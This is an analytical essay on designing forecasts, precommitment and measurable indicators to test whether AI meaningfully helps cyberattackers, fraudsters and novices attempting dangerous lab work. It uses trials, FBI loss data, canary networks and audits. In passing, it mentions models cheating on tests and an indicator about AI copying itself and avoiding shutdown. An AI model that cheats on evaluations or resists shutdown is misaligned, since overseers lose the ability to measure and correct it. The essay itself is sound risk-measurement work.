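Some questions try to exclude cases in which AI was present but unnecessary. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires that the incident "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved". In October 2025 traders gave such an incident a 25% chance by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027. The market mainly concerns harm from AI's own decisions, but this clause is a closer test of uplift than whether the press labels an incident as AI-related. But somebody must judge what would have happened without AI. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) used similar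 causal wording, but its 19% forecast came from only three forecasters, too few to be very informative.

### Forecasts around the Active Site trial

A controlled trial measures what would have happened without AI, so a forecast of its result avoids much of this trouble. While Active Site was running its trial of novices in a laboratory, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report median forecasts of the share who would complete all three core tasks:

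| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical respondent expected AI to more than double the success rate, but no such benefit appeared. The virologists overestimated novices the most, even those working without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

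Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, did best at predicting the Active Site result, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and this was a single trial. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Active Site result is therefore a weak reason to prefer one group's view of uplift.

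Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and made new forecasts. They now expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures look low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back. A repeat trial would show whether the respondents had relied too heavily on one surprising result.

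### Promises to change one's mind

The study's more unusual feature was precommitment, which means stating publicly what one will conclude from a result before it is known. In an earlier study without precommitment, conducted by Murray (2025) in 2024, cybersecurity experts predicted large increases in cybercrime within about a year. By May 2025 losses were rising, but Murray saw no surge that appeared to be caused by AI.

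Murray then considered six explanations and judged two the most plausible, that conventional cybercrime was already so profitable that criminals had little reason to change their methods, and that AI helped with only some steps of an attack. Both are sensible, but someone who accepts them can still believe that large uplift is coming. If the experts had said in 2024 how much a year without a surge should lower their confidence, the miss would have been harder to explain away.

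Active Site wanted its forecasters to do this for biological risk. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. They also asked how this estimate would change if a repeat of the trial in 2026 produced various results:

| Share of the AI group that completes the core tasks | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
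|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If 5% of the internet-only group succeeded and 25% of the AI group did, AI would have made novices five times as likely to succeed, but respondents would only roughly double their estimate of the risk. That is reasonable because would-be attackers face obstacles besides laboratory work, and the estimate includes accidental lab leaks, which novices with chatbots would hardly affect.

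After respondents learned the real result, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately went from 0.18% to 0.10%. The median moved in the direction that the stated estimates implied, which is a mildly encouraging sign that evidence can narrow this dispute.

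This does not prove that people revise their forecasts as they said they would. The published conditional estimates were for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, so they cannot be compared exactly with the reaction to the real one. Group medians also don't show how individuals responded. People who had predicted no benefit from AI were right to leave their forecasts unchanged, but any who did so after predicting a large benefit may have ignored the evidence.

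The range of estimates also became much narrower. Parry and colleagues think that both the trial result and seeing other people's forecasts contributed. People often move towards a group's opinion whether or not it is correct, so not all of the narrowing can be counted as a response to evidence. A cleaner design would show everyone the trial result but show the other forecasts to a random half.

Precommitment also lets both sides find inconsistent estimates before a result gives anyone a motive to hide them, whether or not people later keep their word. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.3% now and would move to 0.7% after a fivefold effect or 0.2% after no effect. If those are the only possible results, the numbers imply a 20% chance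 of the fivefold effect, because 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.3%. If the same person says the fivefold effect is 60% likely, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

The forecasters had agreed on a trial but not on what result would count as real uplift. They were also not chosen as opponents in the dispute, and they had no money or public reputation at stake if they changed their minds. People who have spent years defending one side might find that much harder to do.

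### Forecasts of reported losses

Forecasting questions about FBI loss totals leave little room for argument about wording. In *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022), Good Judgment Open asked whether the FBI's report for 2022 would show losses of at least $9.0 billion. The figure was $10.3 billion, which met the threshold. The question relied on a single official number, but it had no connection to AI.

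The Forecasting Research Institute has since linked the same series to AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked its panel of experts to forecast reported losses under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median forecasts:

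| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

How much would the 2026 figure tell us about which scenario we are in? The answer depends on how far a forecast usually misses. Assume a typical error of 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, which means that the result lands between about 14% below and 16% above the forecast roughly two-thirds of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, a result of exactly $31 billion has this likelihood ratio for rapid over slow progress:

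exp[(ln(31 ÷ 25))² ÷ (2 × 0.15²)] ≈ 2.8

Someone who gave the two scenarios equal chances would then put the probability of rapid progress at about 74%. A result of exactly $25 billion would shift them towards the other scenario, and one near $28 billion would favour neither.

The ratio rises to 10 if the assumed error is 0.10 and falls to 1.8 if it is 0.20. An error of 0.15 is reasonable because annual growth in reported losses varied by about 0.13 on the same scale between 2020 and 2025, although growth has been steadier since 2023. A total of $31 billion would mean that losses grew by about 48% in one year, but they grew just as fast in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released.

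Waiting for later years may not help, because the forecasts move further apart but their errors may grow too. If an independent error of 0.15 arises each year, the typical error for 2028 is about 0.26, and a result of exactly $50 billion has a ratio of about 2.6. The panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031 under rapid progress, which implies an error of about 0.42. With that error in both scenarios, a result of exactly $70 billion has a ratio of only 1.6.

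All these ratios compare fast AI progress with slow AI progress, not uplift with no uplift. Criminals could get a great deal of help from the capable assistant in the slow scenario, and better AI in the rapid scenario might help banks as much as fraudsters. We can also observe the speed of AI progress directly, without waiting for the FBI's report. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* contains expert estimates of uplift itself, but they are for particular kinds of attack, not for a total that the FBI will publish.

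To test uplift with the loss figures, the panel would have to forecast them twice, once assuming AI gives criminals a large advantage and once assuming it gives them none. The two forecasts might be very close. If they were $26 billion and $24 billion for 2026, a result of exactly $26 billion would be about 1.15 times as likely under the first assumption as under the second, and would raise a sceptic's probability of real uplift from 10% to 11%.

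## Which indicators could be fixed in advance, and in what words

A useful test needs a strong indicator, and wording that both sides will still accept after the result goes against one of them. Loss totals would do little to change a sceptic's mind, even if everyone agreed on how to read them. Many earlier forecasting questions were worded too vaguely, so people could dispute the answer.

### What a criterion must name

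Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a check called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who can see the future could say for certain whether the answer will be yes. Many published danger thresholds fail this test. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compare the thresholds that AI developers have set for themselves. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers models that automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Someone could foresee every attack and still not know which targets counted as reasonably hardened.

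Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling meat grown from cell cultures. By late 2021, nobody could tell who had won because the parties had not defined "restaurant" or what it meant to sell something "regularly", so they needed an arbiter. Precise wording can also fail, as in the paper's example of a question about a North Korean missile launch. The launch happened, but the question resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

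To avoid that, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check whether a question is about what a source will publish or about what actually happens. A question about what actually happens should name other sources to use if the main one fails.

A usable criterion has nine parts. The table shows them for one indicator, the number of flaws that attackers exploit soon after disclosure. The thresholds and baseline figures are illustrative.

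| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers exploit new flaws within a month more often than they did in 2025. |
| Data source | VulnCheck's catalogue, counting only evidence from organisations that reported attacks in both years. |
| Frozen definition | A flaw counts if it affects one of 200 listed products and the first known attack came 1 to 31 days after its CVE entry. The list and rules cannot change. |
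| Baseline period | CVE entries from 2025. Suppose 40 of 2,000 flaws counted, or 2%. |
| Threshold | Yes if at least 60 flaws count and they make up at least 3% of the total. No if 48 or fewer count. Otherwise inconclusive. |
| Date | CVE entries from 2027, using evidence published by 31 July 2028. |
| Adjudicator | One person from each side and a third whom both chose, none employed by VulnCheck. A majority decides. |
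| Revisions | Adjudicators ignore changes after 31 July 2028. For the baseline, they ignore changes after 31 July 2026. |
| Fallback | If VulnCheck closes the catalogue or changes its rules, adjudicators recount both years from VulnDB. If they can't, nobody wins. |

The revision rule gives both years the same time for late evidence to arrive, which avoids the truncation error. The product list is fixed because the catalogue's contents shift. VulnCheck found that content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, an unusually large share. The restriction on sources guards against changes in who reports attacks. Seventy-nine organisations were the first to report at least one of those flaws, but six of them were first for 267. VulnCheck had issued the CVE entries for 34 of the flaws, so its staff should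 not judge the result.

The threshold covers both the number and the share of flaws exploited because defenders are finding so many more flaws. Suppose the number of disclosed flaws in the listed products rises to 3,000 and attackers still exploit 2% of them, or 60. A rule based only on the count would resolve yes, although the larger supply explains the whole increase. If attackers exploit 90 of the 3,000, the share has risen too, and supply alone can't explain the increase. In one case, the rule is hard on people who believe AI helps attackers. If attackers exploit 100 flaws out of 6,000, they have more than doubled their output, but the result is inconclusive because the share has fallen to 1.7%.

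Random variation could also produce a yes. If the true rate stayed at 40 and the flaws were independent, the probability of 60 or more would be about 0.2%. Exploitation counts have varied about twice as much as independent events would, which raises that probability to about 6%. If the true rate doubled to 80, the probability of reaching 60 would be 87% with the same extra variation. If random variation were the only alternative to uplift, reaching 60 would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 14. For a reader who sees a 20% chance that better detection or slower patching would produce a yes anyway, the ratio falls to about 4.

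The baseline also limits the claim. Attackers already used AI in 2025, so the draft tests only whether they get more help from it than they did then. A baseline from before 2023 would come closer to measuring the total help AI gives, but the records from those years are much less complete.

### Probabilities before the data

Before the data arrive, each side should state how likely a yes is if uplift is real and how likely it is if uplift is not real. Together with their current belief, these numbers fix their overall probability of a yes:

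P(yes) = P(real) × P(yes if real) + P(not real) × P(yes if not real)

Suppose both sides agree that an indicator has a 70% chance of resolving yes if AI gives real uplift and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A believer who is 80% sure of uplift should then see a 58% chance of a yes, and a sceptic who is 10% sure should see a 16% chance. A yes would raise the believer's confidence in uplift to 97% and the sceptic's to 44%. A no would lower them to 57% and 4%. Either result narrows the gap between them from 70 percentage points to about 53.

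The overall probabilities also show whether a question is worth asking. If both sides put the chance of a yes at 60%, the result can't improve one side's forecasting record relative to the other's. They should look for another question, even if the event would be dramatic.

### Rating the indicators

The table rates the main indicators on the four properties that decide an indicator's worth: manipulability, lag, confounds and diagnostic power. It also rates continuity, meaning how likely somebody is to keep measuring the same thing in the same way. Low ratings are good for the first three properties, and high ratings are good for diagnostic power and continuity. The ratings are judgements that each side could dispute before agreeing on a test.

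| Indicator | Manipulability | Lag | Confounds | Diagnostic power | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated laboratory trial | Low: registered outcomes, blind assessors | High: a year or more | Low: random assignment | High, but only for laboratory skill | Medium: each repeat needs new funding |
| Tests of models alone | Medium: testers choose tasks and computing power | Low: days or weeks | Medium: models sometimes cheat | Low: no people to compare | Low: models soon solve every task |
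| Flaws exploited within 31 days, fixed products | Medium: the publisher decides what evidence counts | Medium: evidence arrives for months | High: more disclosures, slow patching | Medium: measures real attacks, not their cause | Medium: contributing sources change |
| Published time to exploit | High: publishers choose both dates | Medium: late discoveries change it | High: the mix of flaws changes | Low: can fall when attackers are no faster | Low: definitions change |
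| Fixed canary network | Medium: anyone can attack it | Low: days | Medium: ordinary scripts are fast too | Medium: measures speed, not its cause | High, if the operator keeps the same systems |
| Developers' reports and incident tallies | High: publishers select the cases | Medium: often months | High: press interest, better detection | Low: no baseline | Low: attackers can leave monitored models |
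| Audited random sample of incidents | Low: auditors draw the cases | High: investigation, then audit | Medium: some AI use stays hidden | High: tests AI's role directly | Low: nobody runs one yet |
| Underground asking prices | High: advertisements cost little | Low: days | High: supply and demand both move them | Low: opposite causes give the same price | Low: sales move to private channels |
| Exploit brokers' price lists | High: they double as publicity | Low for lists, years for real sales | High: sanctions, safer phones | Low: few confirmed sales | Low: brokers come and go |
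| Valid bug-bounty reports | Medium: sponsors set the rules | Low: months | Medium: more hunters, worse code | Medium for finding flaws, low for attacks | Medium: sponsors pause programmes |
| FBI complaints mentioning AI | Medium: labelling rules can change | High: up to 15 months | High: publicity, victims' own AI use | Low: victims guess | Medium: only one year so far |
| Total reported losses | Low: too large for one party to move | High: up to 15 months | High: reporting habits, bank rules | Low: many causes | High: 25 years of data |
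| Scam payments during Chinese New Year | Low: no motive to fake a dip | Medium: analysts find wallets late | Medium: gangs can change staff | Medium: tests whether AI replaces labour | Medium: depends on private tracing firms |
| Flagged DNA orders | Medium: suppliers set the filters | Unknown: no published total | High: screening is expanding | Low: most flags are innocent | Low: new rules start in 2027 |
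| Biological weapons prosecutions | Medium: officials choose what to disclose | High: often years | High: terrorism comes in waves | Low: too few cases | Medium: court records last, policies change |
| Human-caused epidemics | Low: very hard to fake | High: possibly decades | Medium: origins are hard to establish | Low: quiet years are expected anyway | High: large outbreaks attract attention |

The two indicators with high diagnostic power, the laboratory trial and the audited sample, are slow and would need funding. Most of the free indicators are weak because people collect them for other purposes. This is a fairly strong argument for funding a test instead of looking for one in the news.

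Researchers can still use a cheap indicator to decide when to run an expensive one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose training a statistical model on past experiments to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run human trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold set in advance. In biology, many benchmarks are no longer suitable for this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rules out one widely used set of written biothreat questions as a main indicator because models already score close to the maximum. It rates trials with human experts as the most relevant to risk, but notes that nobody has standardised them.

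### A repeat of the laboratory trial

Active Site's trial could become a criterion with these words:

> By the end of 2028, researchers repeat the trial with 220 novices in each group, using the same core tasks and the three highest-scoring public models on the day they assign the groups, without filters. The answer is yes if the AI group's completion rate is at least 5 percentage points higher, and no if it isn't. Everyone assigned to a group counts, including people who drop out. (Illustrative thresholds.)

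Suppose 7% of novices succeed without AI. A sceptic thinks AI adds nothing, and a believer thinks it raises the rate to 17%. The test has 220 people in each group and counts a lead of at least 5 points, or 11 more successes, as a yes. The chance of a yes is about 2.5% if the sceptic is right and about 96% if the believer is right. A yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 38 in favour of the believer's view, and a no has a ratio of about 0.045. A sceptic who gave that view a 10% chance would raise it to 81% after a yes, and a believer who gave it 80% would lower it to 15% after a no, which are larger shifts on both sides than most other tests could produce.

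The test is much weaker if the truth lies between the two positions. If AI really adds 5 points, each side is about equally likely to win, and both should treat a narrow win with caution. They could reduce this problem by agreeing to update their views on the exact result as well as the yes-or-no answer.

A trial of this size would cost about $5.5 million if costs rose in proportion to Active Site's. The sponsors could save money by running a smaller trial that tests for a larger gap, but it would miss smaller benefits. A developer that feared the result could refuse to provide an unfiltered model, so the fallback should be the highest-scoring open-weight model, which nobody can withhold.

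### Attacks on canaries

A canary network would give a much faster answer about cyberattacks:

> An operator runs the same 100 products, in the same numbers and countries, throughout 2027 and 2028. Each year, a lottery picks 60 newly disclosed flaws that let an attacker take over one of these products remotely without a password. A flaw counts if somebody successfully exploits it on a canary within seven days of disclosure. If 12 flaws count in 2027, the answer is yes if at least 18 count in 2028. (Illustrative thresholds.)

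The threshold is 18, even though the believer expects the number to double to 24, because someone who sets the threshold exactly at the result they expect will lose almost half the time even if they are right. With a threshold of 18, a true doubling would produce a yes about 96% of the time, and an unchanged rate would do so about 4% of the time. These figures assume that attacks on different flaws are independent, which might not hold if one gang is very active. Counting flaws instead of attacks reduces this problem, because a gang that attacks one flaw a thousand times adds only one to the count.

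The operator has to choose the products before the lottery and keep them. Adding whichever products have the most systems online could mislead, because researchers' own decoys can inflate that number. VulnCheck's *Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities May 2026* (2026) notes that the number of visible systems running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, rose sharply after the disclosure of a flaw, and suggests that many of the new systems were decoys. Attackers who learn to recognise decoys may also avoid them, which would lower the number of attacks the decoys record even if attacks on real companies grew.

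A person who had bet on yes could attack the canaries themselves. Metaculus generally rejects questions that reward harmful or illegal acts, and this one comes close to doing so. The operator should keep the addresses secret, and the parties should keep the stakes small. Even then, a yes would show only that attacks had become faster or more common, which could be because somebody wrote a better conventional script rather than because attackers used AI.

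### An audited sample with a causal question

An audit of randomly chosen incidents could go further and ask what AI contributed. This draft sets a stricter standard than the label "AI-assisted":

> Auditors draw 300 intrusions at random from the 2027 cases of ten incident-response companies. AI had a causal role if it completed a necessary step that three specialists, working without AI but with a listed set of conventional tools, typically need at least twice as long to reproduce. The answer is yes if AI had a causal role in at least 20% of the cases, and no if it had one in fewer. (Illustrative thresholds.)

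This draft fails if the auditors can't decide many of the cases. Suppose they find a causal role in 45 cases, rule it out in 165 and can't tell in the other 90. The true share could then be anywhere from 15% to 45%. Counting the unknown cases as no helps the sceptic win whenever attackers delete their traces. If they count as yes, the believer wins before the auditors have examined anything closely, because the 90 unknown cases alone are 30% of the sample.

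In the example, AI had a causal role in 45 of the 210 cases that the auditors could decide, or 21%. One way to reduce the number of undecided cases is to sample only from intrusions where investigators preserved a specified set of logs. The result would then apply only to well-documented intrusions, which probably involve larger companies and less careful attackers, and both sides would have to accept that limit beforehand. They could also agree to treat the result as inconclusive if more than 10% of the sampled cases remain undecided.

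The definition also measures speed on one step, and a faster step may not lead to more victims. AI might halve the time needed to write a program that the attacker could easily have bought, so the auditors should record whether a cheap substitute was available. Even with these problems, this is probably the best available test of whether AI matters in real intrusions, because it compares what the attacker did with what someone could have done without AI.

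### Two tempting criteria that fail alone

A bet that FBI complaints mentioning AI will double would be easy to settle, because the FBI publishes the number. But publicity and victims' guesses that AI was involved would probably raise the number whether or not AI gives fraudsters real help. If a doubling has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, it would take about 13 such results to reach a combined ratio of 10, assuming they were independent. With one report a year, that would take until about 2040, and successive reports aren't independent.

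Underground asking prices should not decide a bet, because a fall can have opposite causes and because the prices are easy to fake. Someone who had bet $1,000 on the median advertised price of a phishing kit could post fifty fake advertisements in an afternoon. The prices could still help explain the result of a stronger test.

### Comparing targets before and after a release

An indicator can rise over time for reasons other than AI, and a comparison group can rule out some of them. Suppose a developer releases a powerful open-weight model on a known date. The model can easily read patches for open-source products, whose code is public, but can extract much less from patches for devices whose makers encrypt the software. If AI helps attackers exploit patches, attacks on the open-source products should grow faster after the release than attacks on the encrypted devices.

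| Flaws exploited within 31 days | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source products | 40 | 70 | +75% |
| Encrypted products | 30 | 39 | +30% |

In this invented example, the encrypted products show what might have happened without the model. If the open-source count had also grown by 30%, it would have reached 52, so the estimated effect of the release is 18 extra flaws. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effects of causes that influence both groups equally, such as a general improvement in detection.

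The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have grown alike without the release. Nobody can observe that directly, but analysts can check whether the groups moved together in earlier periods and whether a made-up release date produces a similar "effect". VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) describes the timing of exploitation in 2025 as highly consistent with 2024. This is encouraging, but it concerns all flaws together, so the two groups could still have moved differently.

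The parallel-trends assumption could easily fail here. Defenders also use AI on open-source code, so disclosures may surge there at the same time and give attackers more flaws to use. Attackers may also change targets. If they stop exploiting ten flaws in encrypted products and exploit ten more in open-source ones, the difference between the groups grows by 20 while the total number of exploited flaws stays the same.

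The parties also have to decide whether "alike" means growth by the same percentage or by the same number of flaws. If it means the same number, nine in each group, the expected open-source count is 49 and the estimated effect is 21 instead of 18. The counts are too small for either estimate to be strong evidence. If both groups had the same underlying growth rate, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The same percentages would be statistically significant only with more than four times as many flaws.

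The same idea could work for fraud. Language models may help scammers most in languages that few of them speak, such as Finnish. Someone who believes AI helps fraudsters could predict that scam losses would rise faster in Finland than in English-speaking Ireland after a model became fluent in Finnish. But bank rules also differ between countries, so comparing language groups within one country would be better.

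### When two indicators count as one

Suppose two indicators both resolve yes, and each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 9. But if both come from the same catalogue, a single change in how its publisher finds attacks could move both. The general rule is:

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given that the first was yes

Suppose two indicators each have a 60% chance of coming out yes if uplift is real and a 20% chance if it is not. If they are independent, the chance that both come out yes is 36% if uplift is real and 4% if it is not, so that result is 9 times as likely if uplift is real. If the second indicator automatically matches the first half of the time and is independent the rest of the time, the probabilities become 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 48% and 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%, and the ratio falls to 4.

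| How often the second copies the first | Combined ratio | A sceptic at 10% moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 50% |
| Half the time | 4 | 31% |
| 90% of the time | 3.1 | 26% |
| Always | 3 | 25% |

The count of flaws exploited within 31 days and the median time to exploit would be near the bottom of this table if both came from VulnCheck. Canary results overlap with the catalogue too, because VulnCheck adds the exploitation its canaries detect to it. A canary test and a catalogue test would be more independent if different organisations ran them, but a worldwide surge in disclosures could still affect both.

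Jackson and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. An analyst can draw one arrow from "better detection" to both indicators so the model doesn't count the same cause twice. People still have to supply the probabilities, and the diagram helps mainly by showing them where they disagree.

### Finding questions that would change minds

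Indicators can also be chosen by asking people who disagree what evidence would persuade them. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views design a study together. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with pioneering the method and describes four steps: the opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle it, gather that evidence, and publish the result together, whichever side it favours.

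Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to fix indicators in advance for a much larger question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the risk went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

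That result is discouraging, but the dispute about uplift should be easier to settle because its claims concern the present or the next few years, and researchers can test them with experiments. The institute also found that the two groups usually cared about different questions. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of harm, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI safe. This suggests choosing, for each side, at least one test of uplift that it finds persuasive, even if the other side thinks that test is second best.

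Conditional trees are a more systematic way to find such questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI. Each gave a probability, named events that would change it, and estimated the new probability after each event. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions and checked each question for cases where its rules would give a false yes or a false no.

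They then ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their belief. It depends on how large the change would be and how likely the event is. The sceptic in the earlier example gives a yes a 16% chance. A yes would raise their belief by 34 points and a no would lower it by 6, so they should expect it to move by about 11 points on average. A disaster might raise their belief from 10% to 90%, but if they give it a 1% chance, the expected movement is only 1.6 points. A bet on the first AI-caused catastrophe is therefore a poor test, even if the catastrophe would be very convincing.

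Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Only eight superforecasters rated the questions, and some of the forecasts were snap judgements, so the exact figure means little. But the popular questions were not chosen for this purpose, so a deliberate search would probably find more informative ones.

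A tree for uplift could be quite small. A sceptic might start with a 10% probability of uplift and move to 20% if canaries record a sharp rise in rapid attacks. They might then move up to 60% if an audit finds that AI often played a causal role, or down to 8% if it rarely did. A believer would fill in the same tree with different numbers. If the two disagree mainly about the audit, the money should be spent on the audit.

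### Reinterpreting a loss

Experience from other fields suggests that many people who lose will explain the result away. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent more than themselves. All of them had finished or nearly finished their projects, so they were probably more open-minded than most.

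Agreeing in advance on how to interpret a result helps only up to a point. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two rival theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Supporters of both theories helped set the predictions and the pass marks, and neutral teams collected data from 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that supporters of one theory published their own reading of the data.

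The remedy is to collect objections before the results are in. A sceptic might say that findings from a laboratory trial with students don't apply to terrorists, and a believer might say that findings about last year's models don't apply to this year's. Each should either get the design changed or agree in writing not to raise the objection later. Policymakers and other onlookers, who may need the answer most, can then see who has changed their criteria, even if neither side changes its mind.

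Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, took this approach to a dispute with even less trust. They repeated an experiment that had seemed to show people sensing the future. Fifteen researchers who accepted the original interpretation and 14 who rejected it reviewed the plan until they agreed it was sound. The data went straight to a public website as participants produced them, and outside auditors monitored the work. Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, compared with 53.07% in the original study and 50% by chance. These safeguards would make it hard for the losing side to blame the result on hidden data or a biased experimenter.

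### Gaming and the choice of threshold

Publishing an indicator gives people a reason to manipulate it, but the parties can make this harder without keeping the rules secret. They could choose the 200 software products privately and publish a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody could work out the list from the code, but once the list was released, anyone could confirm that the parties hadn't changed it. A lottery after the deadline could decide which incidents auditors examine, so that companies wouldn't know in advance which files to tidy up.

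These measures protect against outsiders better than against the people who run the test, because a canary operator knows where its systems are and a model developer knows when a trial will start. Outside auditors should have access to the raw records, and nobody who produces the data should bet on the result. Small stakes also help, because a $1,000 bet and some public embarrassment are unlikely to corrupt a security company, but a law restricting a company's products when the count reached 60 might.

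No single threshold can suit cyberattacks, biology and fraud, and none is needed. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Phil Tetlock to use clusters of questions that give early signs of which future is coming. For uplift, each kind of harm would have its own cluster and its own verdict. Cybersecurity could use the canaries, the exploited flaws and the audit. Biology would rely mainly on the laboratory trial, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that biology has no single test equivalent to the simulated network attack in cybersecurity. Fraud could use a random sample of banks' refund cases and a comparison of scam operations before and after they start paying for AI.

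The size of effect that matters also differs between harms. A 10% rise in successful phishing might justify better email filters, while a 10% rise in the number of people able to make a dangerous virus might justify restricting a model. The parties should base each threshold on the decision it would change, then check that the test is large enough to detect an effect of that size. A sceptic could win the bet on biology and lose the one on fraud without contradiction.
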